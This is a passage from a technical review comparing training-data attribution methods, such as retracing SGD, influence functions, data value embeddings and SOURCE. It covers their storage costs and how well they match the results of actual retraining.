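This is the influence function with an extra factor of $1-(1-\eta h)^n$ in each direction of curvature $h$. In Suzuki and colleagues' setting, the factor is almost exactly 1 for a curvature of 1 and about 0.08 for a curvature of 0.001, so the loop acts much like damping. Wang and colleagues derive the same connection for long runs, where the average retraced score approaches the influence function if the parameters, Hessian and learning rate are held fixed.

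Suzuki and colleagues justify the shortcut by arguing that the parameters change little during the last epoch, but they don't report the size of the change. Over ten runs on each of two datasets, removing the examples that the method rated most harmful improved test accuracy about as much as removing those picked by Hara and colleagues' last-epoch version. This supports using the method to clean data, but it doesn't show that the scores match the effects of removing single examples.

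### Recomputing the missing steps

A program can also save the full state at a few checkpoints and recompute the states between them when the backward pass needs them. This requires extra computation but does not change the estimator.

For a run of 10,000 updates, the program could save every 100th state as a checkpoint. The backward pass then loads the last checkpoint, reruns the 99 updates that follow it and stores the resulting states. It works backwards through those states, then deletes them before moving to the previous checkpoint. The program never holds more than about 200 states, and the recomputation amounts to one more training run.

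Splitting the run repeatedly in half saves more space. The program keeps the state at the start, the state halfway through, the state halfway through the second half, and so on to the end. When it has used the states in one part, it reruns training from the nearest earlier stored state to recover the preceding part, which it splits in half in the same way. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) generalises this to a tree in which each stretch of training is split into $k$ parts. A larger $k$ means more stored states and less recomputation. *MAGIC* uses this algorithm, called Replay.

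The next table applies these schemes to the 124-million-parameter model with Adam. The extra computation excludes the backward pass itself.

| States saved over 10,000 updates | Most states held at once | Space | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state | 10,000 | 15 TB | None |
| Every 100th state | About 200 | 0.3 TB | About 1 training run |
| Repeated halving | About 14 | 0.02 TB | About 6 training runs |

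*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that offers two trade-offs between disk space and computation. With the original Replay scheme, disk space grows as $\log T$ and computation as $T\log T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. The paper's own alternative keeps computation proportional to $T$ but needs disk space proportional to $\sqrt T$.

Training fewer parameters also shrinks each state. Quirke and colleagues retraced the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, or about 1,000 updates. A state containing all the parameters and Adam's averages would take 84 GB. They trained small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters, and left the original weights fixed, so the changing state was only the adapters and their averages. The results therefore describe the data's effect on the adapters, which might differ from its effect in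 full fine-tuning.

Recomputation works only if the run is reproducible. A program that restarts from step 200 must reach the same parameters at step 250 as the original run did. It therefore needs the same batches and random numbers, and it must round every result the same way. Rounding can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0 if the addition is done first and 1 if the subtraction is. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and later updates can amplify the resulting differences.

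*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a system for auditing fine-tuning. Some operations have no deterministic version on some processors, so the system saves the affected layers at every step and recomputes only the others. Quirke and colleagues provide a deterministic training program. A simple way to check a replay is to continue each recomputed stretch to the next saved checkpoint and compare the recomputed state with the saved one.

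If exact recomputation is impossible, one can approximate the training between checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues' library includes one such method, SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the approximate Hessian as constant within each. For data value embeddings, Wang and colleagues suggest treating the run as if it had made a single update between neighbouring checkpoints. Both methods need checkpoints saved during training. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen often release only the final checkpoint, so outsiders can retrace their own fine-tuning of these models but not the original training.

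### Saving gradients instead of parameters

Data value embeddings need no parameters from earlier steps, because their backward recursion uses only gradients. However, the recursion needs a separate gradient for every example in every batch. With a batch of 64 and 124 million parameters, these gradients take about 32 GB per update, 64 times as much as the parameters. The recursion also maintains a $p\times p$ matrix, which would take about 60 million GB. Wang and colleagues use several techniques to make the method practical.

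Gradient decomposition reduces the storage needed for each example's gradient. Suppose a layer multiplies an input $a$ with $d_1$ entries by a weight matrix to produce an output $s$ with $d_2$ entries. For one example, the gradient with respect to the weights is the outer product of $a$ and the loss gradient $\partial\ell/\partial s$. Storing these two vectors takes $d_1+d_2$ numbers instead of $d_1d_2$. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, that means 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. Ordinary training already computes both vectors, so getting them doesn't require a separate backward pass for each example.

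Decomposition doesn't help with long texts, because each token has its own pair of vectors. For 1,024 tokens, the pairs contain 3.9 million numbers, more than the gradient does.

Random projection works for text too. The program multiplies $a$ and $\partial\ell/\partial s$ by fixed random matrices $P_a$ and $P_s$ with $r$ rows each. The outer product of the two short vectors equals a random projection of the full gradient:

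$$(P_a\otimes P_s)\Big(a\otimes\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s}\Big)=(P_aa)\otimes\Big(P_s\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s}\Big).$$

With $r=32$, each layer's gradient shrinks to 1,024 numbers, however large the layer is. For text, the program sums the small outer products over the tokens.

This works because random projections approximately preserve dot products, and the recursion compares gradients only through dot products. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, a standard random projection to 1,024 dimensions typically gives a dot product within about 0.03 of zero. An error of that size is small enough for strongly aligned gradients but can hide weak relationships, and the recursion combines many such errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge they have no guarantee on the relative error of the final embedding. They also run the recursion separately for each layer, which saves memory and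 computation but ignores interactions between layers.

In their largest efficiency test, they used a 410-million-parameter language model trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. They compared the embeddings with LoGra, an efficient implementation of influence functions that also uses random projection:

| | Data value embedding | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 171 GB | 170 GB |
| Training examples processed per second | 668 | 42 |
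| Peak GPU memory while saving gradients in training | 64.6 GB | Not applicable |
| Peak GPU memory after training | 0.84 GB | 63.6 GB |

The same 171 GB would hold the model's uncompressed parameters from only about 100 updates. The embeddings' sixteenfold speed advantage comes partly from using gradients saved during training, whereas LoGra computes every training gradient again at the final model. Someone who hasn't saved those gradients would have to train again to get this advantage. Once the vectors are on disk, both methods answer queries at the same speed.

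Wang and colleagues also describe influence checkpointing, which divides the run into $K$ segments and computes the embeddings for all of them in parallel, each relative to the model at the end of its segment. Multiplying these embeddings by the propagation matrices of the later segments then gives embeddings for the final model. With enough processors, this cuts the waiting time by up to a factor of $K$, but it doesn't reduce storage. It also estimates each example's influence on the model at the end of each segment, which shows how that influence changes during training.

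### Why AdamW needs masks

Random projection doesn't work for AdamW-influence, Deng and colleagues' version of the estimator for AdamW, because AdamW scales each parameter's step separately. Suppose a model has two parameters, AdamW divides the first one's gradient by 1 and the second one's by 100, and the projection adds the two entries. The gradients $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ both project to 2. After AdamW's scaling they should project to 2 and 0.02, but we can't tell from the stored 2 alone which gradient it came from.

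Deng and colleagues use a random mask, which selects a random subset of the parameters once and keeps only their entries in every gradient and running average. Each selected parameter keeps its own scaling. When memory allows only a small subset, the scores depend heavily on which parameters it contains, so the program repeats the calculation with several masks and averages the scores. Deng and colleagues used ten masks for each of their language models.

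Averaging reduces this noise but leaves a bias. For example, suppose plain SGD has a learning rate of 0.1, an existing parameter change of $(1,1)$ and a later example with gradient $(1,1)$. The dot product is 2, so the later update shrinks the change to $(0.8,0.8)$. A mask that keeps only one parameter gives a dot product of 1 and shrinks that entry only to 0.9. The other mask also gives 0.9, so averaging the two doesn't remove the error. With small masks, the estimate can miss most of later examples' effect through curvature. Deng and colleagues describe no correction for this bias.

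AdamW-influence also takes more memory and computation, because it tracks the two running averages as well as the parameters. In the next table, $p$ is the number of entries kept after projection or masking, and $b$ is the batch size.

| | Data value embedding | AdamW-influence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding for each use of an example | $p$ | $p$ | 1 |
| Matrix held during the recursion | $p^2$ | $3p^2$ | 3 |
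| Gradients and averages saved per update | $bp+p$ | $bp+3p$ | About 1 |
| Computation per update, in order of magnitude | $bp^2$ | $3bp^2$ | 3 |

Storing the two running averages adds only 6% to the saved data when the batch size is 32, because the gradients of the individual examples take up most of the space.

### One query or many

Retracing needs a new backward pass for each query, although queries known in advance can share the recomputed parameters. Stored embeddings can be reused for any number of queries.

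Quirke and colleagues generally recommend using a method as close to differentiating through the whole run as time and computation allow. But they note that a reusable store of gradients becomes attractive when there are many queries.

| Method | What it stores | Cost of one query | Cost of many queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retracing | Batches, learning rates and parameters for every update | One backward pass through the run | One pass per query |
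| Last-epoch retracing | The same, for the last epoch only | One pass through the last epoch | One pass per query |
| Final parameters only | Final parameters, plus the last epoch's batches and learning rates | One pass through the last epoch | One pass per query |
| Checkpoints with recomputation (*MAGIC*) | Full optimiser state at selected updates, plus batches and learning rates | 3 to 5 times the computation of training | Grows in proportion to the number of queries |
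| Data value embedding | A compressed gradient and an embedding for each use of an example | One recursion over all gradients, then dot products | Dot products only, after the same recursion |
| AdamW-influence | Masked gradients, running averages and embeddings | About 3 times the recursion above for each mask, then dot products | Dot products only, after the same recursions |

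## How well the estimates match actual reruns

Testing an estimate requires repeating the training run without the example and comparing the final model with the original one, usually by their loss on validation data. The rerun can start from a state saved just before the first update that the removal affects. Removing an example from just the last epoch means repeating at most one epoch, but removing it from every epoch can mean repeating almost the whole run. Most published tests therefore use small models, few examples or both.

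### Noise in the reruns

Two training runs with the same random seeds can still differ, because graphics processors can round differently each time. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 ten-epoch training runs of a small graph neural network produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Rounding also varied when the trained models made predictions, so a careful test needs both training and evaluation to be deterministic.

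Software settings can make operations deterministic, but only across processors of the same type. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) warns that the same training on two types of processor, such as Nvidia's V100 and H100, can produce models with similar accuracy but very different predictions. Both runs in a comparison should therefore use the same type. Rerunning training with nothing removed tests the setup, since the final parameters should be exactly the same.

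Without this control, rounding noise can hide the effect of a single example. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, varying only the rounding in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines. The standard deviation of the test loss was 0.0083, about the same as when they varied only the starting parameters. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) found that processor noise contributed more to the variation between runs than the starting parameters or the batch order.

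Suppose that removing one photograph raises the average test loss by 0.0001. If the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 0.0083, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.012, over 100 times the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the effect's size would require averaging about 55,000 runs with the photograph and 55,000 without it. Deterministic operations remove this noise, and in Summers and Dinneen's setting they slowed computation by only about 15%.

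When training is deterministic, the difference between two runs is repeatable, but it may still be hard to predict. In another experiment, Summers and Dinneen made training deterministic and changed one starting weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows. After three epochs, the original model had an accuracy of 30.85% and the altered one 41.27%. Both ended near 90%. Over 100 runs, however, such one-bit changes produced about as much variation in the final models as new random starting parameters did.

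Leaving out an example usually changes the parameters by far more than one bit. When training is this unstable, much of the measured influence comes from amplifying a small difference, and a linear estimate cannot predict that effect once the runs are far apart. The instability depends on the model and the training. Summers and Dinneen trained for 500 epochs with a peak learning rate of 0.4, and the final variation gradually fell as they introduced noise later in the run. Linear models stayed close to the original run throughout, which is one reason to expect better estimates for logistic regression than for neural networks.

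### Hara and colleagues' test

Hara and colleagues kept their test small enough to rerun training without each example in turn. They drew 200 training examples and 200 validation examples from each of three two-class problems that Shi and colleagues later reused: Adult, the newsgroups and MNIST. They trained a logistic regression and a network with two layers of eight ReLU units on each problem. The network trained for 10 epochs in batches of 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, for 100 updates in total. The logistic regression trained for 5 to 20 epochs in batches of 5, with a decreasing learning rate.

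They then reran training without each of the 200 examples in turn and compared the true influences with the estimates from the SGD-influence estimator and the influence function. They repeated this 100 times with new random samples, which required 20,000 counterfactual runs for each model and dataset. The table gives the averages, with the Jaccard index for the 20 most influential examples.

| Model and data | Tau, SGD-influence estimator | Tau, influence function | Jaccard, SGD-influence estimator | Jaccard, influence function |
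|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Adult | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression, newsgroups | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Network, Adult | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Network, newsgroups | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Network, MNIST | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The SGD-influence estimator did better in all six cases. Kendall's tau varied between repetitions by up to 0.16, but averaging over 100 repetitions reduces the uncertainty in the average to less than 0.02. Even the smallest gap in tau is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

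The absolute scores are less impressive for the networks. A tau of 0.45 means the estimates put about 73% of pairs in the right order, compared with half for guessing. On the newsgroups, a Jaccard index of 0.25 corresponds to finding 8 of the 20 most influential examples, compared with an average of 2 for a random choice. A reviewer of Hara and colleagues' paper called the network estimates "understandably bad" compared with those for logistic regression. In Shi and colleagues' later test, the estimator's tau for the network was lower, at 0.22 to 0.41.

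### Was the comparison fair?

The test scores each method against the counterfactual run, which is what the SGD-influence estimator approximates. The influence function instead estimates how the minimum of the training loss would move, so when training stops before reaching a minimum, even a perfect estimate of that movement could score badly. This limits what the comparison shows about the influence function. The SGD-influence estimator's own scores are still informative, because a method can fail to predict the quantity it was designed for, as the network results show.

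The other objection is to the damping constant. For the networks, Hara and colleagues used 1.0, a hundred times the constant Koh and Liang had used for theirs, and did not report trying other values. A large constant hides most of the differences in curvature. For example, the undamped inverse is 100 times as large in a direction with curvature 0.001 as in one with curvature 0.1. Damping of 0.01 reduces that ratio to 10, and damping of 1.0 reduces it to about 1.1. At 1.0, the influence function is therefore little more than a dot product of two gradients at the final model.

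One reviewer asked whether a badly chosen damping constant could explain the large gap on MNIST. Testing several constants and reporting the best would have answered the question. Without that test, the network results show only that the SGD-influence estimator beat one heavily damped version of the influence function.

The logistic regression results don't have this problem, because Hara and colleagues added the constant only for networks. However, they computed the inverse-Hessian product with 200 steps of an iterative solver, using a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. In a direction with curvature 0.01, this solver gets less than a fifth of the way to the solution. Part of the influence function's error could therefore come from stopping the solver early, unless the regularisation kept every curvature well above 0.01.

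### Tests of data value embeddings

Wang and colleagues tested data value embeddings on a tenth of MNIST. They trained a network with 128 hidden units by plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.01. They then picked 100 training images at random and, for each one, reran training with the image removed either from the last epoch only or from every epoch. When they removed it from every epoch, they compared the true change with the sum of the image's embeddings. They used full gradients, so random projection added no error.

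The embeddings' estimates correlated strongly with the true changes in both versions, after 3 epochs and after 10. Estimates from influence functions correlated very weakly after 3 epochs and almost not at all after 10. With a small convolutional network trained for 10 epochs, the embeddings' Spearman correlation was 0.82 for removal from the last epoch and 0.68 for removal from all epochs.

Removing an image from only the last epoch is the easier test, because the estimate passes through at most one epoch of later updates. It is also unfair to influence functions, which give an image the same score whether it is removed from one epoch or all of them. Removing the image from every epoch is fairer, and it also provides some evidence on the damping question, since the influence function failed even with damping of only 0.001. But Wang and colleagues computed the influence function with LoGra,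 which adds its own approximations, so the result doesn't show how an accurately computed one would have performed.

The larger tests of data value embeddings were indirect because actual reruns would have taken too much computation. In one test, an 18-layer network that had already learned from a larger image collection was trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them deliberately mislabeled. Each method was scored on how well it separated the wrong labels from the right ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Data value embeddings scored 0.667 and influence functions 0.654, a gap well within the variation between runs. KNN-Shapley, which scores an image by comparing it with similar images, reached 0.760.

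Influence functions nearly matched the embeddings at finding wrong labels, even though their estimates had almost no correlation with the results of actual reruns. The datasets and networks differed between these tests, but the contrast suggests that a method can find wrong labels without accurately predicting the effect of removing an example. The embeddings had a clearer advantage in choosing training data. A model trained on the 40% of images with the highest embedding scores classified 51.8% of test images correctly, compared with 45.0% for influence functions and 46.1% for a random choice. These models were trained in new runs, so the test also depends on how well the scores carry over from one run to another.

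### Exact derivatives and groups of examples

The embeddings' errors come both from approximating the derivative, for example by replacing the Hessian with something easier to compute, and from extrapolating linearly to full removal. Computing the derivative exactly leaves only the extrapolation error.

*MAGIC*, like Chen and colleagues, tests its estimates by removing random groups of training examples instead of single examples. Both predict each group's effect by adding its members' scores, retrain with all randomness fixed, and compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses. Chen and colleagues retrained 300 models for each fraction of the data removed.

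| Model and test | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10, *MAGIC* | 0.96 | – |
| Fine-tuning of a language model with 2 billion parameters, *MAGIC* | 0.97 | – |
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning of a language model with 92 million parameters, Chen and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.996 |

On the first of these tasks, the best approximate method in the *MAGIC* comparison reached 0.25, and on the second, the approximate methods did no better than guessing. The exact derivatives also predicted the size of the changes, while the approximate methods were off by orders of magnitude. Much of the gap probably comes from inaccurate computation. Some of it arises because the approximate methods estimate what a training procedure does on average, while the test measures what happens in one run.

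The fall from 0.91 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 is due to the linear approximation alone. Chen and colleagues used the same exact derivatives for both removal fractions and held the randomness fixed, so only the size of the removal changed. The language model showed no such fall. Its fine-tuning lasted only 256 updates, at a peak learning rate of 0.000005, so its parameters were unlikely to move into regions with different curvature.

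These high scores seem hard to reconcile with Hara and colleagues' network results. Their estimate, a sum over the example's appearances, is also the exact derivative for plain SGD and a smooth loss, yet its tau was only 0.45 on two of the three datasets. That corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.63 if the values are roughly normally distributed. One example was 0.5% of their training set, which is no larger than the fraction removed in the group tests.

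Smoothness is one likely reason. *MAGIC* requires that a small change in the examples' weights changes the derivative only a little, and notes that many standard training routines fail this condition. Meeting it can mean changing the model or the training settings. Another option is to train for a few hundred updates first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the data used in those updates. Hara and colleagues made no such adjustment, and their ReLU units break the smoothness assumption.

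Testing groups also makes high correlations easier to get. Suppose the predictable effects of single examples have a standard deviation of 1, and instability adds an unpredictable change with a standard deviation of 5 to every rerun. Even a perfect linear score would then have a correlation of only 0.20 with the measured effects of single examples. For random groups of 500 examples (1% of CIFAR-10), the predictable effects have a standard deviation of about 22. If the unpredictable part stays at 5, the correlation rises to 0.98.

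A score near 1 for groups doesn't show that a method ranks single examples well. Deng and colleagues' tests of AdamW-influence, which removed one example from one step, gave correlations from 0.09 to 0.84, but those estimates also contain computational errors. Testing exact derivatives on the same large models, removing one example at a time, would show how much of the difference in correlation comes from using groups.

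### Cleaning MNIST and CIFAR-10

For larger networks, Hara and colleagues tested whether removing the training examples estimated to be most harmful improves the model. They trained convolutional networks on 50,000 MNIST digits and 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and ranked the training images by their estimated effect on the loss over 10,000 validation images. They then removed the images ranked most harmful, retrained, and measured the error rate on separate test images. They repeated this with 30 random splits into training and validation data.

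Removing the images selected by the SGD-influence estimator lowered the error rate by a statistically significant amount when between 10 and 1,000 images were removed from MNIST, or between 10 and 100 from CIFAR-10. With 100 images removed, the error rate fell in 25 of 30 splits on MNIST and in 26 of 30 on CIFAR-10. Influence functions also produced some significant but smaller improvements. Removing random images, or images flagged by either of two outlier detectors, produced no significant improvement. One of the detectors mostly flagged photographs with noisy or vivid backgrounds, while the SGD-influence estimator selected images with confusing shapes or backgrounds.

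However, the retrained model in the main experiment skipped these images only in the last of its 20 epochs. Hara and colleagues say only that they chose this because it worked well. They also retrained with the images missing from all 20 epochs, and in an appendix they plot the results and report that the error rate fell after cleansing. But they don't distinguish between the two kinds of retraining when they discuss the significance tests and the 25 and 26 improved splits, so they give no separate figures on these for full removal.

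The practical advice is to retrace only the last epoch, which worked about as well as retracing the whole run. The main experiment favours that shortcut, though, because it left the images out of that epoch alone. Only a test of full removal can show whether the shortcut also works for deleting images from the dataset.

Shi and colleagues removed the images that each estimator rated most harmful and retrained from scratch without them, using the same datasets, batch size, learning rate and number of epochs. They averaged the results over five seeds. On MNIST, removing 10 images chosen by ACC-SGD-IE, which corrects the sum over appearances for the missing example's own curvature, lowered the error rate from about 0.875% to 0.72%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest error rate with ACC-SGD-IE was 15.5%, after removing 100 images, compared with about 15.8% for the uncorrected estimator.

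Shi and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 result as a 30% improvement in error reduction, but the error rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments on the same dataset, the accuracy of otherwise identical runs had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. If these networks varied as much, the difference between two averages of five runs would have a standard error of about 0.15 points, so the advantage would be roughly two standard errors. Choosing the number of removed images by its test error further weakens the evidence, because the lowest of several noisy error rates tends to understate the true error.

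## Why unconverged training favours retracing the run

Hara and colleagues designed SGD-influence for models that stop training early, to which the influence function's derivation doesn't apply. The argument for retracing such a run has four steps:

1. The influence function estimates how far a minimum of the training loss moves when an example is removed.
2. A model that stopped early is not at a minimum.
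3. In a finite run, the parameters have had time to respond fully to the removal only in directions of high curvature.
4. Retracing counts only the updates that took place, so it estimates this partial response.

The third step matters most. The training loss still has a nonzero gradient when the run stops, but that gradient acts on both the original and counterfactual runs, so to first order it cancels when we subtract one run from the other. Stopping early still affects the result because the difference between the runs has had too little time to settle.

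### How far a finite run responds

Take gradient descent on the full training set, with a constant learning rate $\eta$ and a constant curvature $h$ in some direction. Let $g$ be the removed example's gradient in that direction, and assume that it stays the same throughout training. Each update multiplies the existing parameter difference by $1-\eta h$ and adds the missing gradient:

$$d_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)\,d_t+\frac{\eta g}{N}.$$

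Starting from zero, $n$ updates add up to a geometric series:

$$d_n=\frac{\eta g}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(1-\eta h)^k=\frac gN\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^n}{h}.$$

The influence function has $1/h$ in place of the last fraction. The table compares the two for a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 updates, leaving out the common factor $g/N$.

| Curvature | Finite run | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
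| 0.1 | 6.34 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 10 | Undefined |
| −0.01 | 10.5 | −100 |

At a curvature of 1, the run has responded fully, and the influence function agrees with retracing. At 0.001, the run has completed only 1% of the response, so the influence function's estimate is 100 times too large. A constant gradient of 1 can't move the parameter more than 10 in 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 unless negative curvature amplifies the movement. When the curvature is negative, the influence function also has the wrong sign, because it gives the shift of a maximum and gradient descent moves away from a maximum.

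When the curvature $h$ is positive and the learning rate $\eta$ is below $2/h$, longer training closes the gap between the run's response and the influence function, because $(1-\eta h)^n$ goes to zero as the number of updates $n$ grows. At a curvature of 0.001, the response takes about 46,000 updates to come within 1% of the influence function. At a curvature of −0.01, the gap widens with training, and the response reaches 172 after 1,000 updates.

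This matters because nearly flat directions affect predictions. In their paper on better inverse-Hessian products, Wang and colleagues computed influence functions for two small image classifiers using only the directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Leaving out the flatter directions clearly lowered the correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining.

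### A sum that does not vanish

In an appendix, Hara and colleagues relate their estimator to the influence function in a way that hides this difference. They compute $H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the example's gradient, with an iterative solver that starts at $v$ and has step size $\gamma$. If we use the same Hessian at every step, $n$ steps of the solver give

$$(I-\gamma H)^n v+\gamma\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(I-\gamma H)^k v.$$

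They keep the first term, which resembles their one-epoch estimator, and write the sum as $O(\gamma)$, which they ignore when $\gamma$ is small. But the sum has $n$ terms, so it isn't always negligible when $\gamma$ is small. If $H$ is positive definite and $\gamma$ is small enough, the sum converges to $H^{-1}v$ as $n$ grows, while the first term goes to zero. With a curvature of 1, a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps, the first term is 0.00003 and the sum is 0.99997. With a curvature of 0.001 and the same step size and number of steps, the first term is 0.99 and the sum is 9.95.

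Likening a single gradient carried through later updates to the influence function is misleading, because that gradient corresponds to only one term of the series represented by the inverse Hessian. The influence function should be compared with the sum of these carried gradients over all of an example's appearances in a long run.

### Damping has much the same effect as stopping early

A good reply to the argument is that nobody has to use an undamped influence function. Damping replaces $1/h$ with $1/(h+\lambda)$, which limits the estimate in flat directions, as early stopping does. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the paper that introduced SOURCE, derives a constant that matches the length of the run:

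$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\eta n}.$$

In steep directions, both the damped influence function and the finite run give about $1/h$. In flat directions, both give about $\eta n$. For the run in the table above, the matching constant is 0.1:

| Curvature | Finite run | Influence function with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 6.34 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 9.9 |
| −0.01 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
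| −0.2 | 31.2 | −10 |

For curvatures between 0 and 10, the damped estimate is never too large and at most about 23% too small. It fails when the loss curves downward more strongly than the damping can offset, as in the last row. Using the Gauss–Newton matrix would prevent the wrong sign, but the estimate would still leave out the growth.

Stopping the solver early also adds damping. Wang and colleagues show that $J$ solver steps of size $\alpha$ have nearly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the curvature. The solver is a short run of gradient descent on a quadratic approximation of the loss.

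These formulas help explain why Hara and colleagues found their estimator more accurate than the influence function. They trained their networks for 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, so the matching damping constant was 0.1. They set it to 1.0 instead, which corresponds to a run of about 10 updates.

Their logistic regression on the newsgroups had the opposite problem. Its learning rates add up to about 0.39, which corresponds to a damping constant of about 2.6. They added no damping, and their solver's 200 steps with momentum were equivalent to a constant of about 0.05. The influence function therefore described a run about 50 times as long as the real one. The loss was convex, so non-convexity can't explain the influence function's lower score. The result supports the argument about early stopping, but better damping might have removed much of the gap.

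The matching constant also depends on the optimiser. Momentum of 0.9 makes the effective learning rate ten times as high, so the constant should be a tenth as large. For optimisers such as Adam, the SOURCE paper derives a different amount of damping for each parameter, so no single constant matches the run.

### What the final model leaves out

Even with the right damping, an influence function uses one gradient and one Hessian from the final model, so it doesn't account for the steps that training took to get there.

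The influence function ignores the order of the data, which is part of that history. In a flat direction, using an example once at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameters ten times as far as using it once at 0.01 with the same gradient.

An example's gradient usually changes during training as well. Suppose its component in a flat direction falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over 100 updates as the model learns the example. At a learning rate of 0.1, leaving the example out changes the parameter by 5.5 (again without the factor $1/N$). An influence function with matching damping multiplies the final gradient, 0.1, by 10 and so estimates a change of 1.

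Changing curvature matters too, as two runs with a constant gradient of 1 and the same learning rate show:

| Curvature in updates 1–50 | Curvature in updates 51–100 | Finite run | Influence function with matching damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

The influence function works well in the second run because the steep phase erases almost all the effect of earlier training. In the first run, the influence function treats all of training as if it had been flat.

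A learning-rate schedule causes little error by itself when an example is missing from every update. If the curvature and the example's gradient stay constant, the response is

$$\frac gN\cdot\frac{1-\prod_t(1-\eta_th)}{h},$$

which for small learning rates depends almost entirely on their sum. But if the curvature or the gradient changes, the schedule determines how much each phase of training counts. One damping constant can't represent that.

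SOURCE deals with these changes by treating each segment of the run separately. For a segment with $K$ updates, average learning rate $\bar\eta$, average Hessian $\bar H$ and average example gradient $\bar g$, it estimates the parameter difference that arises within the segment as

$$\frac1N\big(I-e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g.$$

This is the finite-run formula with an exponential in place of the power. Each later segment multiplies the difference by its own $e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}$. With one segment per phase, SOURCE gives 6.0 and 1.0 for the two runs in the table.

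With only one segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function with matching damping. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* mostly uses three segments and six checkpoints, which takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same Hessian approximation. SOURCE averages over an example's possible positions within a segment, so it still can't distinguish an early use from a late one in the same segment.

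### Tests on models that stopped early

The SOURCE paper tests the argument by predicting the strength of concrete and classifying small pictures of clothing. The training data had corrupted target values or 30% of the examples relabelled, and training lasted only three epochs to avoid overfitting. The paper compares each method's predictions with the average results of retraining on random halves of the data.

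Influence functions did worse than TracIn on both tasks, although they had done better on models trained close to convergence. SOURCE had the highest correlation with retraining. The models were retrained with several seeds, so SOURCE didn't benefit from being compared with models that repeated the original run's batches. SOURCE also beat influence functions on linear models that hadn't converged, which suggests that stopping early causes errors in influence functions even when the loss is convex.

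However, these tests removed half of the data. In the paper's tests that removed a single example, the correlations of all the methods fell sharply, so the advantage for groups may not carry over to individual examples.

Influence functions also have trouble with training in stages. In another test, a model learned from digits rotated by some angles and then from digits rotated by another, and each method had to attribute its final behaviour to examples from the earlier stage. The influence function could not separate the stages, so it treated all the data as one dataset. SOURCE gave each stage its own segment, and its scores agreed better with retraining. In both the early-stopping and the two-stage tests, SOURCE scores from one run typically beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs.

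Wang and colleagues gave influence functions the damping that SOURCE implies, and their tests included the three-epoch clothing task. Computing inverse-Hessian products more accurately improved both SOURCE and influence functions in almost all settings. Part of the error attributed to unconverged training may therefore come from an inaccurate inverse Hessian. A fair comparison should use matching damping and an accurate solver for both methods.

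In *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, Xu and Wu (2025) directly compare retracing with influence functions. Their method estimates how an example's effect changes over any chosen window of updates. When the window covers the whole run, the method is the same as Hara and colleagues' sum over appearances. They used retraining without single examples as the reference and averaged over 16 runs.

For a network trained on MNIST, retracing had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with the true changes, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for influence functions. The gap was much smaller on the newsgroups data, where retracing had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 and influence functions 0.80 for a network, and 0.99 and 0.94 respectively for logistic regression. The advantage evidently depends heavily on the task. Xu and Wu's formula for the influence function has no damping, so adding a matching damping constant might have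 narrowed the gap on MNIST.

An example's score over a window of training measures how its earlier effect fades as well as what it contributes during the window. The method computes how much leaving the example out from the beginning of training changes the parameters at the end of the window, then subtracts the change at the start. In the three-example run used to derive the estimator, leaving out A changed the parameter by −2 just after A's update and by −0.75 at the end. A window over the last two updates therefore gives A an influence of +1.25, although neither update uses A.

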